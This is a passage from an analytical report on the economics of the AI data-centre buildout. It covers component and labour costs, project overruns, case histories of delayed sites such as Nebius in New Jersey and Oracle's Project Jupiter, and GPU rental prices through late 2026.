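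In Bernstein's breakdown, which predates these increases, memory makers receive 3 to 4% of a data centre's total cost and storage accounts for 1 to 1.5%. If memory is 4%, a 60% price rise adds 2.4% to the total. Three quarterly rises of that size would quadruple the price and add 12% to the total, more than the table's figure for a 50% rise in the price of all electrical systems.

Data-centre owners might not pay the whole increase. Nvidia buys the memory for its processors, and with a gross margin of about 70%, it could absorb some of the cost. Owners are more exposed on parts they order separately. Intel's average price for server processors rose 27% in a year, according to Tunguz, even though it sold fewer of them.

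Nvidia's gross profit is one of the largest items in a data centre's budget. If its processors are 39% of total spending and it keeps 70% of their price as gross profit, that profit is about 27% of the cost of the data centre. Suppose competition reduced the margin to 50% while manufacturing costs stayed the same. The processors would become 40% cheaper and the whole site about 16% cheaper. Companies that had not yet built would benefit, but those that had already paid the old price would have to compete with owners whose costs were lower.

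### Electricians and other skilled workers

AI data centres need more electricians and pipefitters than most buildings of their size, since electrical and mechanical systems make up about four fifths of the construction cost. The largest recent survey of the labour shortage, by AGC and the construction training body NCCER, received 1,830 responses in July and August 2026. In AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81% of firms with openings for electricians said the jobs were hard to fill. The figure was 77% for heating and cooling technicians and about three quarters for plumbers.

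Firms blamed labour for delays more often than anything else, with 42% reporting that shortages of their own or subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. Electrical equipment was blamed by 29%, an owner's order to stop or redesign the work by 28%, and slow approvals or other government delays by 26%. However, the survey covers construction in general, including work such as road building that needs little switchgear, and only 28% of the firms had worked on a data centre in the past year. Contractors also notice worker shortages directly, whereas the wait for a grid connection is usually the owner's problem.

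AGC campaigns for more training money and more work visas, so it benefits from evidence of a shortage. Yet some of its findings are evidence against one. The share of firms reporting delays from labour shortages was down from 45% a year earlier, and slightly more firms had cut their workforce than had expanded it. Workforce growth was mainly at large contractors, with 79% of those with revenue above $500 million taking on more people. Of the firms that reported on the effects of data centres, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers and 49% said the projects had put pressure on wages.

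The shortage is worse at remote sites, such as in West Texas, because small towns do not have several thousand spare electricians and pipefitters. Contractors therefore bring in crews from other states and pay for their travel and housing. Many people dislike working away from home. In the AGC survey, 83% of firms had lost new field employees within 90 days, and travel and scheduling demands were the third most common reason, after mistaken expectations and the physical strain of the job.

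Suppose, as an invented example, that the electrical work at a 1 GW site takes 10 million hours. A crew of 4,000 working 50 hours a week finishes in 50 weeks, but if the contractor can find only 3,200 electricians, the work takes more than 62. If those 3,200 work 60 hours a week, they finish in 52 weeks, provided tiredness doesn't slow them down. At $60 an hour, with time and a half above 40 hours, going from 50 to 60 hours a week adds about $40 million to the wage bill.

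The ten weeks saved are worth far more than $40 million to a developer that owes interest on a finished building, but nothing if the site is still waiting for a substation. Developers with power available can therefore outbid almost anyone for electricians, which helps explain the $750,000 salaries that Bryant reports for the best electricians. Such salaries are exceptional, but 55% of firms in the AGC survey had raised base pay for hourly workers by more than in the year before.

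### How many workers the industry needs

ABC estimated that American construction needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026, its lowest estimate since 2021, according to ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* (2026). ABC expects the number to rise to 456,000 in 2027. Its model uses the past relationship between inflation-adjusted construction spending and employment, in which each extra $1 billion goes with about 3,450 more jobs, and then adjusts for vacancies, unemployment and retirements (Roofing Contractor, 2026). Because most of the need in 2026 came from retirements, as ABC told Woodworking Network (*Construction industry must attract 349,000 workers in 2026 despite macroeconomic headwins*), the estimate is a poor measure of the effect of AI.

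Fortune (2026) links ABC's estimate to the $700 billion that five technology companies planned to spend in 2026, up from $400 billion the year before. At 3,450 jobs per billion dollars, the extra $300 billion gives more than a million jobs. This would be a serious overestimate, because computers make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. The other third, $100 billion, gives 345,000 jobs, and even that is probably too many, because some of the money buys factory-made transformers and chillers, and some is spent outside the United States.

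Official figures do not suggest a general shortage. Construction employed about 8.31 million people in January 2026, and the unemployment rate among people who had last worked in the industry was between 5% and 6.9% that winter, according to Amtec's *The State of the U.S. Construction Workforce* (2026). The rate always rises in winter, but many people were evidently available. The scarcity is in particular trades, and unemployed roofers cannot do electricians' work. Specialist contractors on nonresidential projects, including electrical firms, added 95,000 jobs between August 2024 and January 2026, while ABC was reducing its estimate for the industry as a whole.

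Some of the labour shortage would exist without AI. In the AGC survey, 29% of firms reported some effect from immigration enforcement in the previous six months, and 12% said workers had left or stayed away because of actual or rumoured raids. Retirements also reduce the supply of workers every year. A data centre may therefore be late because of labour shortages that also affect the construction of hospitals and factories.

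### Prefabrication and training

Builders need fewer workers on site if factories assemble parts of the data centre, such as electrical rooms or cooling units, and deliver them nearly complete. Deloitte argues that this helps with both labour and scheduling, because a factory is not exposed to bad weather or to a lack of tradespeople in one remote place. The factory still needs electricians, but it can operate where they live and keep them in one job for years. It can also assemble the electrical rooms while the builder pours the foundations.

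Prefabrication reduces flexibility because the developer has to settle the design before the factory starts. AI chips change quickly, and if a new generation needs more cooling per rack, the developer may have to modify units it has already paid for. Prefabrication also does not help when a project lacks a transformer or grid connection.

Training works more slowly, and AGC expects that even large new investments will take years to produce enough qualified workers. The investment firm BlackRock has pledged $100 million for workforce training, according to GlobeSt, and 35% of firms in the AGC survey had started or increased spending on training and professional development. Half the firms said applicants lacked the skills or certificates for the job, down from 57% in 2025.

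### How often large projects overrun

Most large projects exceed their budget or schedule, with or without a bubble. Bent Flyvbjerg has gathered data on more than 16,000 of them in 136 countries. According to Think Insights, 91.5% of these went over budget, finished late or both. Lin summarises a table from Flyvbjerg's book *How Big Things Get Done* in which every type of project went over budget on average. Nuclear-waste storage was the worst, with a mean overrun of 238%. Energy Skeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes the book's figures for nuclear power stations, which had a mean cost overrun of 120% and took 65% longer than planned.

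Sightline found that 26% of data-centre capacity had slipped in 2025, which looks modest next to Flyvbjerg's figure. The two are not equivalent, because Flyvbjerg's figure includes projects that were on time but over budget, and Sightline measured against dates that developers may have announced late in the process. Still, they suggest that data-centre delays are normal.

This limits how much analysts can learn from an overrun. Suppose 91.5% of projects miss their budget or schedule when there is no bubble, and all of them do when there is one. Learning that one more project had missed would then raise an estimated 40% chance of a bubble only to 42%. The size of the overruns could be more informative, but analysts would first have to separate the effects of prices and tariffs from those of poor planning.

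Data centres share features with both the types of project most likely to go to plan and those least likely to. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) explains that solar and wind farms are the most likely to go to plan because workers assemble them from standard parts. A data centre also consists of many identical halls and racks. But many developers are building their first one, or one several times larger than any they have finished. A site with its own gas plant and pipeline is also more like a one-off power project.

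One-off projects sometimes overrun by enormous amounts. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, compares 23 project types using a number called alpha, which measures how quickly overruns become rarer as they get larger. Doubling the size of an overrun makes it one eighth as likely if alpha is 3, but still half as likely if alpha is 1, where a few very large overruns dominate the total. At 1 or below, the theoretical average overrun is infinite, so the average of past projects is no guide to the next one.

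Information technology was the only type with an alpha that low. That result does not apply directly to data centres, which are largely construction projects. The paper's suggested causes, custom designs and hasty decisions, may be more relevant, since developers competing to open first have a strong reason to decide quickly. The paper recommends modular construction and slower planning.

Many apparent overruns are also changes of plan, such as a switch from Blackwell racks to more powerful Vera Rubin ones. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth* lists design changes, larger scope and inflation as recurring explanations in reviews of big projects. It adds that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one its planners first costed.

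### What a fall in prices would mean

Rising input prices are consistent with both a bubble and a healthy boom, since builders can pay them with investors' money. A fall in prices would be more informative, but only together with other evidence. For example, the steel index fell by 30% in 2022 as post-pandemic shortages eased, while American builders remained busy.

After the pandemic, memory manufacturers had a glut that cost them more than $20 billion and led them to cut production by up to 40%. Tunguz explains that the AI boom made this worse at first, because companies postponed buying ordinary servers to pay for AI processors, and server shipments fell 22% in 2023. Someone who followed only memory prices that year could have concluded that demand for computing was collapsing.

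New factories for transformers, turbines and memory should open in 2027 and 2028, so those prices may fall even if demand holds up. A cut in tariffs would have the same effect on metal prices. Electricians' wages would be a better signal of demand, because the industry cannot train large numbers of electricians in a year. If their pay fell across the country and contractors were laying them off, developers would probably be building less. Layoffs at one site would be weak evidence, since crews always leave when the work is finished.

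## Case histories of delayed and cancelled projects

The history of a single data-centre project can sometimes show why it was late, which price indices and national surveys can't. If the owner named a completion date, outsiders can use satellite images and official filings to see what was missing when that date passed, and compare that with the owner's explanation. They can also see whether the customer still wanted the site once it was ready.

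### Nebius in New Jersey

In March 2025, Nebius (2025) announced a data centre of up to 300 MW in New Jersey. The developer, DataOne, had never built one in the United States. It planned to have 25 MW ready by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year, and hoped to save time by using precast concrete and factory-assembled parts.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from company statements and satellite images. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added about two months. The shell went up very quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer. In September a DataOne executive still described delivery as imminent, although images from that month show only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof. In mid-December about 25 MW was running, and workers were still installing the second batch of chillers. The first 50 MW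 was complete in January or February 2026.

Weak demand does not explain this delay. In September 2025, when the site was already behind schedule, Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion over five years for computing there, with an option to raise that to $19.4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft turns to Nebius in nearly $20B AI infrastructure deal* (2025). If Microsoft had doubted it needed the capacity, the missed dates would have given it good reason to wait.

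The overly short schedule was a large part of the problem. The first 50 MW took ten or eleven months, and even that was very fast for the industry. Late equipment accounts for only about two of the six or seven months of delay.

The site has grown slowly since then. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) still listed 50 MW in August 2026, half of what DataOne promised for the end of 2025. Permits may have contributed to the delay. DataOne first planned to power the site with 36 gas engines and now plans on fuel cells, according to the data firm Cleanview, which also describes a heated public meeting about noise, air quality and water. The city of Vineland has issued two stop-construction orders. It alleges that work on the fuel cells and a tank for liquefied gas began before the city approved them, as WHYY reported in *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data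 center*.

### Core Scientific and CoreWeave in Texas

In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific was converting a bitcoin mine into a data centre for CoreWeave, which planned to use it to supply OpenAI. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a start date of 1 November 2024, a completion date of 29 December 2025 and an estimated cost of $635 million.

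Knuhtsen and colleagues follow Core Scientific's explanations for the delays at Denton from quarter to quarter. The company first told investors it would begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by mid-2025. It then decided to expand Denton by 70 MW, and reported permitting problems and a redesign of the building's systems because Nvidia had changed its GB200 computers. It still promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025, a total that may have included other sites. By the summer it was blaming weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect that a transformer exploded, but offer no proof.

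Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) dates the site's progress from satellite images and company disclosures. The first 8 MW started on 31 May 2025, so Core Scientific did begin by mid-2025, but with only 3% of the site's current capacity. The site had 67 MW running at the end of 2025, 131 MW in March 2026 and 262 MW by early July. The seven buildings were therefore finished about six months after the date in the state's record.

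Newspapers attributed the delay to rain. Storms and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Those 60 days account for about two of the six months of delay. Bad weather can delay a project for longer than it lasts, for example if a crew leaves for another job, but the permits and the redesign probably account for much of the rest. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that an experienced builder would have allowed for such problems in its schedule and budget.

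CoreWeave told investors that a third-party developer had caused the delay. Its market value fell by $33 billion, according to *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025). That is more than three times the $9.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates the whole site cost, including chips. Investors were presumably worried about more than the delay at this campus, since CoreWeave had heavy debts.

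CoreWeave took the space at Denton as it opened. By January 2026 it had more than 16,000 AI chips running there, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026), and the capacity in use doubled between March and July. Core Scientific, the landlord, has since scheduled work on an eighth building, which would be unlikely if CoreWeave had used the storms as an excuse.

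### Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico

In November 2026 Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI near Santa Teresa, had finished buildings but no electricity. The developers had planned to have an on-site gas plant working by the last quarter of 2026. Two approvals delayed the plant, one for its emissions and one for its gas pipeline.

The emissions problem began when the developers split the plant in two and asked for permission to emit 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from one half and 249.97 tons from the other. A plant counts as a major source at 250 tons and faces a stricter review. State officials calculated that the halves could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, they postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. State legislators had asked for the hearing, according to Source NM.

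Oracle (2026) then announced in April that it would replace the turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. The change cut expected nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year but required a new air quality permit application, which the state had to decide by 23 November. The hearing officer set the hearing for October but moved it to 14 September after the developers complained that October left too little time. Opponents' lawyers objected that they could not review thousands of pages by then, according to KANW's *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center’s air quality permit application rescheduled* (2026).

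The September date was not met either. The state's Supreme Court had paused the case and refused to restart part of it (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). About two weeks later the court rejected two challenges and let the process resume (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). In mid-October the developers were still waiting for the permit and had not started building the power plant (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

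In early November, the developers joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing. Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, notes that the developers had never asked for more time before. They may have needed it to prepare their case, or the permit may have become less urgent because there was no gas to burn.

The pipeline is only 17 miles long and was expected to cost $60 million. A contract from September 2025 promised gas by 15 August 2026. In March the state's land commissioner refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission filed a protest because the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route (KANW, *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center*, 2026). The commission opened a full review in May. The land commissioner refused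 again in July (Schulz, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*, 2026). A month later the pipeline company moved the opening to 1 February 2027 (The Next Web, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, 2026).

A lawyer for the developer Yucca Growth Infrastructure told the hearing officer that her client would lose $325 million a month from November. If that is right, one month of delay would cost more than building five such pipelines. At 8%, it would take about $49 billion of debt to produce that much interest, so the figure probably includes lost rent or penalties, and she had an obvious reason to choose a high one. Even a much smaller loss would justify paying almost any price for the pipeline. But the developer can't buy this approval the way it can pay electricians overtime to work more hours.

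In August, when the pipeline was nearly six months behind, Oracle's spokesperson said that the project "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Under that schedule, customers would be using the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues base their 2029 forecast on sworn filings in which the pipeline company said it had found no workable route that avoided state land and no way to avoid the full federal review.

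Both forecasts could be wrong if Oracle delivers gas by truck. Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* that the company has trucked gas to a data centre in Salt Lake City for more than a year and is considering the same for Jupiter. The pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day. A road tanker of liquefied gas holds very roughly 800 to 1,000, so replacing the pipeline would take 400 to 500 deliveries a day. Trucks might therefore supply a first building well before 2029 but could hardly supply the whole campus, so Oracle could claim to have met its date while most of the site still had no power.

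Work has continued anyway. The developers told the county in July that the project had employed nearly 2,800 construction workers. An owner that had lost its customer could have used the pipeline's refusal as a reason to stop, although Oracle's contracts may leave it little choice.

### How permits and opposition cause delay

Opponents of a data centre can usually slow it down without winning a case. At Jupiter, comments led to a hearing, which led to arguments about dates, and lawsuits temporarily stopped the hearing. According to Osipov's account of the lawsuits, the local groups' lawyers object to the fuel cells on the same grounds as the turbines, so a cleaner design did not end the dispute.

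Large companies try to prevent opposition by paying for things a town wants. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. They also list at least four counties in Indiana that had frozen data-centre construction by April 2026, although, as in Maine, there was little construction to stop.

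A missing permit limits supply as much as a missing transformer does, but it does not raise equipment prices. It may even lower them slightly, because a stalled developer can delay its orders. Someone who looked only at switchgear prices could therefore miss this kind of shortage. Data-centre rents should still rise, as in any other shortage.

### Oracle's other sites for OpenAI

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some of its data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied that any site needed for its contractual commitments was late, and said it had agreed the timetable with OpenAI.

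Bloomberg's story about Oracle's plans and Oracle's answer about its contractual obligations could both be true. Suppose a contract requires a building by the end of 2028, and the builder plans to finish it by the end of 2027. If the work falls a year behind that plan, the company can still truthfully deny a contractual delay.

This case is weaker evidence than the Denton case. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and described some of the sites but did not give an account of each project, so outsiders cannot check the stated cause against satellite images. Shortages of electricians and materials are plausible at remote sites, but so are other problems. According to Osipov, Oracle has announced on-site gas plants for two more OpenAI projects, both in Texas, and these could face permit or pipeline problems even with enough workers.

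### Microsoft's dropped leases

The best-known case cited as evidence of falling demand is Microsoft's. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that the company had abandoned some leases. On 26 March they said it had cancelled or postponed a total of 2 GW in the United States and Europe over six months. They said Microsoft withdrew because it had more supply than its current demand forecast required, and attributed most of the withdrawal to its decision not to take on more training work for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*.

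*Microsoft abandons data centre projects in US and Europe, sparking oversupply fears*, a Bloomberg story carried by the South China Morning Post, left out the qualification about Microsoft's own forecast. It reported that the analysts blamed an oversupply of AI computing clusters without specifying whose, so a surplus at one company appeared to be a surplus across the industry.

Microsoft replied that it was well placed to meet growing demand and still planned to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure that financial year, though it might slow or adjust its building in some areas. It had recently changed its agreement with OpenAI to let OpenAI use other cloud companies, Silicon UK reported. Much of the work that Microsoft turned down could therefore go to a competitor such as Oracle. TD Cowen also said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the abandoned capacity.

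Within six months Microsoft was renting heavily again. It signed the Nebius contract in September 2025. By mid-October it had made four deals in two months with Nscale, the last for a Texas site of up to 240 MW with about 104,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). Later that month its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors she expected capacity to stay short until at least mid-2026. Capacity was evidently still short in October 2026, when Microsoft said it had spent less than planned because capacity was delivered late.

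TD Cowen had the facts right, and its narrow explanation may have been right too. Those who concluded that demand for AI was falling were wrong for at least the next year and a half. They saw a buyer cancel but did not check whether the workload had moved elsewhere. Microsoft's forecast may also have been too low, in which case cancelling the leases was a mistake and showed little about anyone else's demand.

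Microsoft may still be worried about a surplus even though it has returned to renting. Its contract for the New Jersey site lasts five years, while Cleanview lists a ten-year commitment from Nebius to DataOne. If demand disappoints after 2030, Microsoft can leave, but Nebius will still owe rent. Renting from neoclouds lets a hyperscaler get computing quickly and pass much of the long-term risk to them.

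### Nscale's sites in England and Norway

In September 2025, Nscale and Microsoft announced a data centre at Loughton, in Essex. It was to start with 50 MW and house 23,040 Nvidia chips, with Microsoft as the main customer. The opening has already moved from 2026 to 2027. According to Eastern Eye, the first postponement happened because Nscale wanted newer Nvidia chips, not because of power. The newspaper also reports that a local council demanded proof that the site would not raise residents' electricity bills.

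In July 2026 Nscale learned that the 90 MW grid connection for its UK data centre would not be ready for the 2027 opening (Pratty 2026, *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*), and it began talking to the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. Nscale may owe penalties if it has promised computing capacity by a fixed date, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*.

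If a customer left a site like this, the lack of power would be enough to explain it. A company that needs chips in 2027 has to rent them elsewhere if the building has no electricity, however strong its own sales are. As with a cancelled equipment order, analysts can test whether demand has fallen by checking whether the customer then gets a similar amount of capacity from another supplier.

OpenAI was in talks to use an Nscale campus at Narvik, Norway, marketed as part of its Stargate programme, but withdrew without reaching an agreement. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at the site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Since Microsoft was ready to take the space, a lack of power can't have been the main obstacle. The more likely explanations are OpenAI's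 finances, the price or a change in its plans.

ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that OpenAI also paused its Stargate project in Britain, citing energy costs and regulation. This explanation is partly about demand, because expensive electricity stops a project only if the expected income is too low to cover it. Including the Abilene expansion, OpenAI has now stepped back from three sites. This is a reason to watch its ability to pay, though OpenAI could also be choosing the cheapest of many offers.

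Narvik quickly found a replacement tenant, so the market there was not weak in April 2026. But that tenant, Microsoft, already rented much of the campus. The landlord therefore depends more heavily on one customer, and it may find no replacement if Microsoft also changes its mind.

### Why companies blame suppliers

A company that is late has good reasons to blame its suppliers or other outside causes. Investors take a shortage of transformers as a sign that customers want more than the company can deliver, whereas admitting that customers have lost interest would lower forecasts of its revenue. Many contracts also excuse a builder from penalties for delays caused by storms or other events outside its control, so the builder gains by blaming its own planning mistakes on bad weather.

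CoreWeave blamed the developer for the delay at Denton, and the developer blamed the weather, among other things. Each was telling the truth about part of the delay. Listed companies risk lawsuits if they lie to investors, so their explanations are more likely to be selective than false. They usually don't say that the causes they name explain only part of a delay.

Companies also adjust their accounts of a project to suit the audience. In late July the lawyer for Jupiter's developer, who needed an early hearing, warned a state official that New Mexico was in danger of losing the project entirely. About two weeks later Oracle, which needed to keep investors calm, assured the public that the project was on schedule. Robin (2026) conceded in a company blog post, *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s Power Plan*, that residents were asking how they could believe anything Oracle said after its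 story had changed, and called this "a fair question".

Outside analysts have their own interests, and SemiAnalysis advertises the delays it caught early. Its account of New Jersey is persuasive because anyone with the same images could count the chillers. Its suspicion about an exploding transformer deserves much less weight, because nobody else can check it.

### What the cases have in common

Case histories show how a delay happens. Prices and surveys would not have revealed that a $60 million pipeline could hold up a campus of this size, or that a site could remain full after a customer withdrew. But case histories are poor evidence of how often each cause occurs, because journalists and analysts choose projects that make a good story.

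Suppose 100 data centres are late, 90 because of equipment or permits and 10 because a customer withdrew. If reporters cover every withdrawal but only one in ten of the other delays, readers will see 10 stories about customers and 9 about equipment or permits. They will conclude that lost customers cause most delays, when the true share is a tenth. News coverage can also understate that share, since a small developer whose tenant quietly fails to sign may never appear in the news.

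In the table, the promised date is the one that the company or its filings first gave for the capacity in question.

| Project | Promised | Latest known state | Cause the evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by end of 2025 | 50 MW in August 2026 | Unrealistic schedule and late equipment, later perhaps permits |
| Core Scientific, Denton | End of 2025 | 262 MW running by July 2026 | Permits, redesign and weather |
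| Oracle, Project Jupiter | Power by late 2026 | Finished buildings without power in November 2026 | Permits, a blocked pipeline and local opposition |
| Oracle's other OpenAI sites | 2027 | 2028, according to Bloomberg; Oracle denies any contractual delay | Labour and materials, with little outside evidence |
| Microsoft's dropped leases | No public date | Microsoft renting heavily again by September 2025 | Work for OpenAI moving to other suppliers |
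| Nscale, Loughton | 2026 | Waiting for a grid connection in July 2026 | A wait for newer chips, then the grid |
| Nscale, Narvik (OpenAI's share) | No public date | Microsoft took the capacity in April 2026 | OpenAI's own decision, for reasons it has not explained |

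## Rental prices for computing and empty space in data centres

The Narvik campus quickly found a new tenant in April 2026. Almost any owner of working AI chips could have done the same that spring, because most providers had sold out. By late November, some providers were cutting their rents. Under the price-and-quantity test, lower rents can be a sign of falling demand. But a chip's rent depends on who rents it and for how long, and the published indices often disagree.

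### How companies rent a chip

Providers quote rents in dollars per chip per hour. At $2 an hour, a chip rented all year brings in about $17,500. Customers who rent on demand pay by the hour and can stop at any time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers set a fixed on-demand price and seldom change it. When demand weakens, more chips stand idle at first, and providers cut the price only if they decide they need to attract customers.

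Most of the money is in contracts of three months to five years, which buyers and providers negotiate privately. AI companies sign the longest contracts and may rent 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at once. Neoclouds like these deals because they can borrow against several years of promised income. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive measure of a shortage, since it attracts both smaller customers and large customers that need more than they have reserved.

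Renting a chip on a long contract normally costs less per hour than renting on demand, because the provider doesn't have to worry about the chip standing idle. In April 2026, however, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper. Some buyers were paying extra to be sure of having chips later. Buyers this worried about supply may also rent more than they need, just as builders place duplicate orders for transformers.

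The rent of an older chip should normally fall even while demand for AI grows. Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does four times as much work as an old one. Customers can then get an hour's worth of the old chip's work for $1.50, so they have no reason to pay much more than that for the old chip. Its owner has already bought it and will usually accept $1.50 an hour if that covers electricity and upkeep. But if the new chips are sold out, customers can't switch to them, and the old chip's rent can rise.

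### The H100 from 2024 to 2026

On-demand rents for the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, passed $9 an hour that year, according to Tunguz. The table shows later rents in dollars per chip per hour, using data from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | No figure | 2.50–3.10 |
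| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

The composite index combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces with survey results, and gives hyperscalers more weight. The one-year figures show the middle half of the prices that more than 100 buyers and sellers reported in a survey.

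Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, but the composite index fell slightly. Someone who followed only the composite would have missed the shortage. The composite probably lagged because it relies partly on posted prices, which SemiAnalysis says often change only after the contract market has moved.

SemiAnalysis sells this data and helps to arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in the market. But another data firm, Silicon Data, found the same change of direction. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, says that rents fell for all chips in 2025, and that on-demand rents at neoclouds rose by 15 to 20% in the first part of 2026.

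Most observers expected the H100 to become much cheaper to rent as Nvidia delivered its faster Blackwell chips. Instead, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to demand from AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more computing than a chatbot. Limited supply also kept rents up. As memory prices soared, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations. The higher rents therefore overstate the growth in demand.

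The indices still differed in late 2026. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The advertised figure came from only 36 listings. In late November Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page showed $3.10. An apparent fall from $3.53 to $2.74 could be a switch from one index to another, so only changes within the same index are informative.

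### Newer chips and the price cuts of November 2026

Blackwell rents have moved much more than H100 rents. The B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 later that year, according to Financial Times findings cited in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. Tunguz reports that on Ornn's index of actual rental deals, the B200 cost $2.31 in early March 2026 and $4.95 about six weeks later. In late November, Silicon Data put the B200 at $6.94 and the newer B300 at $7.59.

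By then rents had started to fall from their peaks. Parekh reports that on Ornn's index, the rent for a B300 had dropped 24% since mid-October. The rent for an H200, an improved version of the H100, was down 16% from its recent peak, and the rent for a B200 was down about 9%. The B200 still cost 48% more to rent than in late August.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI chips, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying roughly the lower price, so the cut removed a premium that only small customers had paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, which SpaceX is offering to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53.

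$5 is a discount, but it is about two and a half times what an H200 rented for in early March. Tunguz says the B200 then cost only 28 cents more than the H200, which implies an H200 rent of about $2.03. A landlord who expected AI demand to collapse would probably ask for less.

More supply could explain much of this. JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to the technology news site The Information, which Parekh cites. New American rules also stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, and suppliers may send those chips to the United States instead. Even if demand is as strong as before, SpaceX has good reason to find tenants before the new chips arrive, because its customers can leave with 90 days' notice.

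Other reports suggest that some customers have rented too much. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. In December, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they did not need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds that one of these startups earns tens of millions of dollars a month, so it is not a failed business selling off assets. Its chips reportedly stand idle between training runs.

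Customers can sublet computing capacity even when demand is strong. SemiAnalysis had heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting them in the spring, at the height of the shortage. A startup that pays $4 an hour can profit from scarcity by subletting at $6, or limit its losses by subletting at $3. The reports from brokers sound more like subletting at a loss, but they are anonymous and don't give the rents.

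### Empty space in finished buildings

Data-centre landlords usually charge by the kilowatt per month. At JLL's average construction cost of $11.3 million per megawatt, a landlord needs roughly $120 per kilowatt per month before electricity and maintenance, if they must recover 13 cents a year for each dollar spent on construction, as in Epoch AI's model.

North American data centres have very little empty space. At the end of 2025 JLL expected vacancy to stay at zero for several years, according to GlobeSt. Much of the space under construction is also pre-let, meaning that tenants have signed before the building is finished. As noted earlier, the pre-let share in mid-2026 was 80% in CBRE's markets and 95% in JLL's wider count. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) puts the value of leases signed in 2026 at $1.3 trillion by mid-October.

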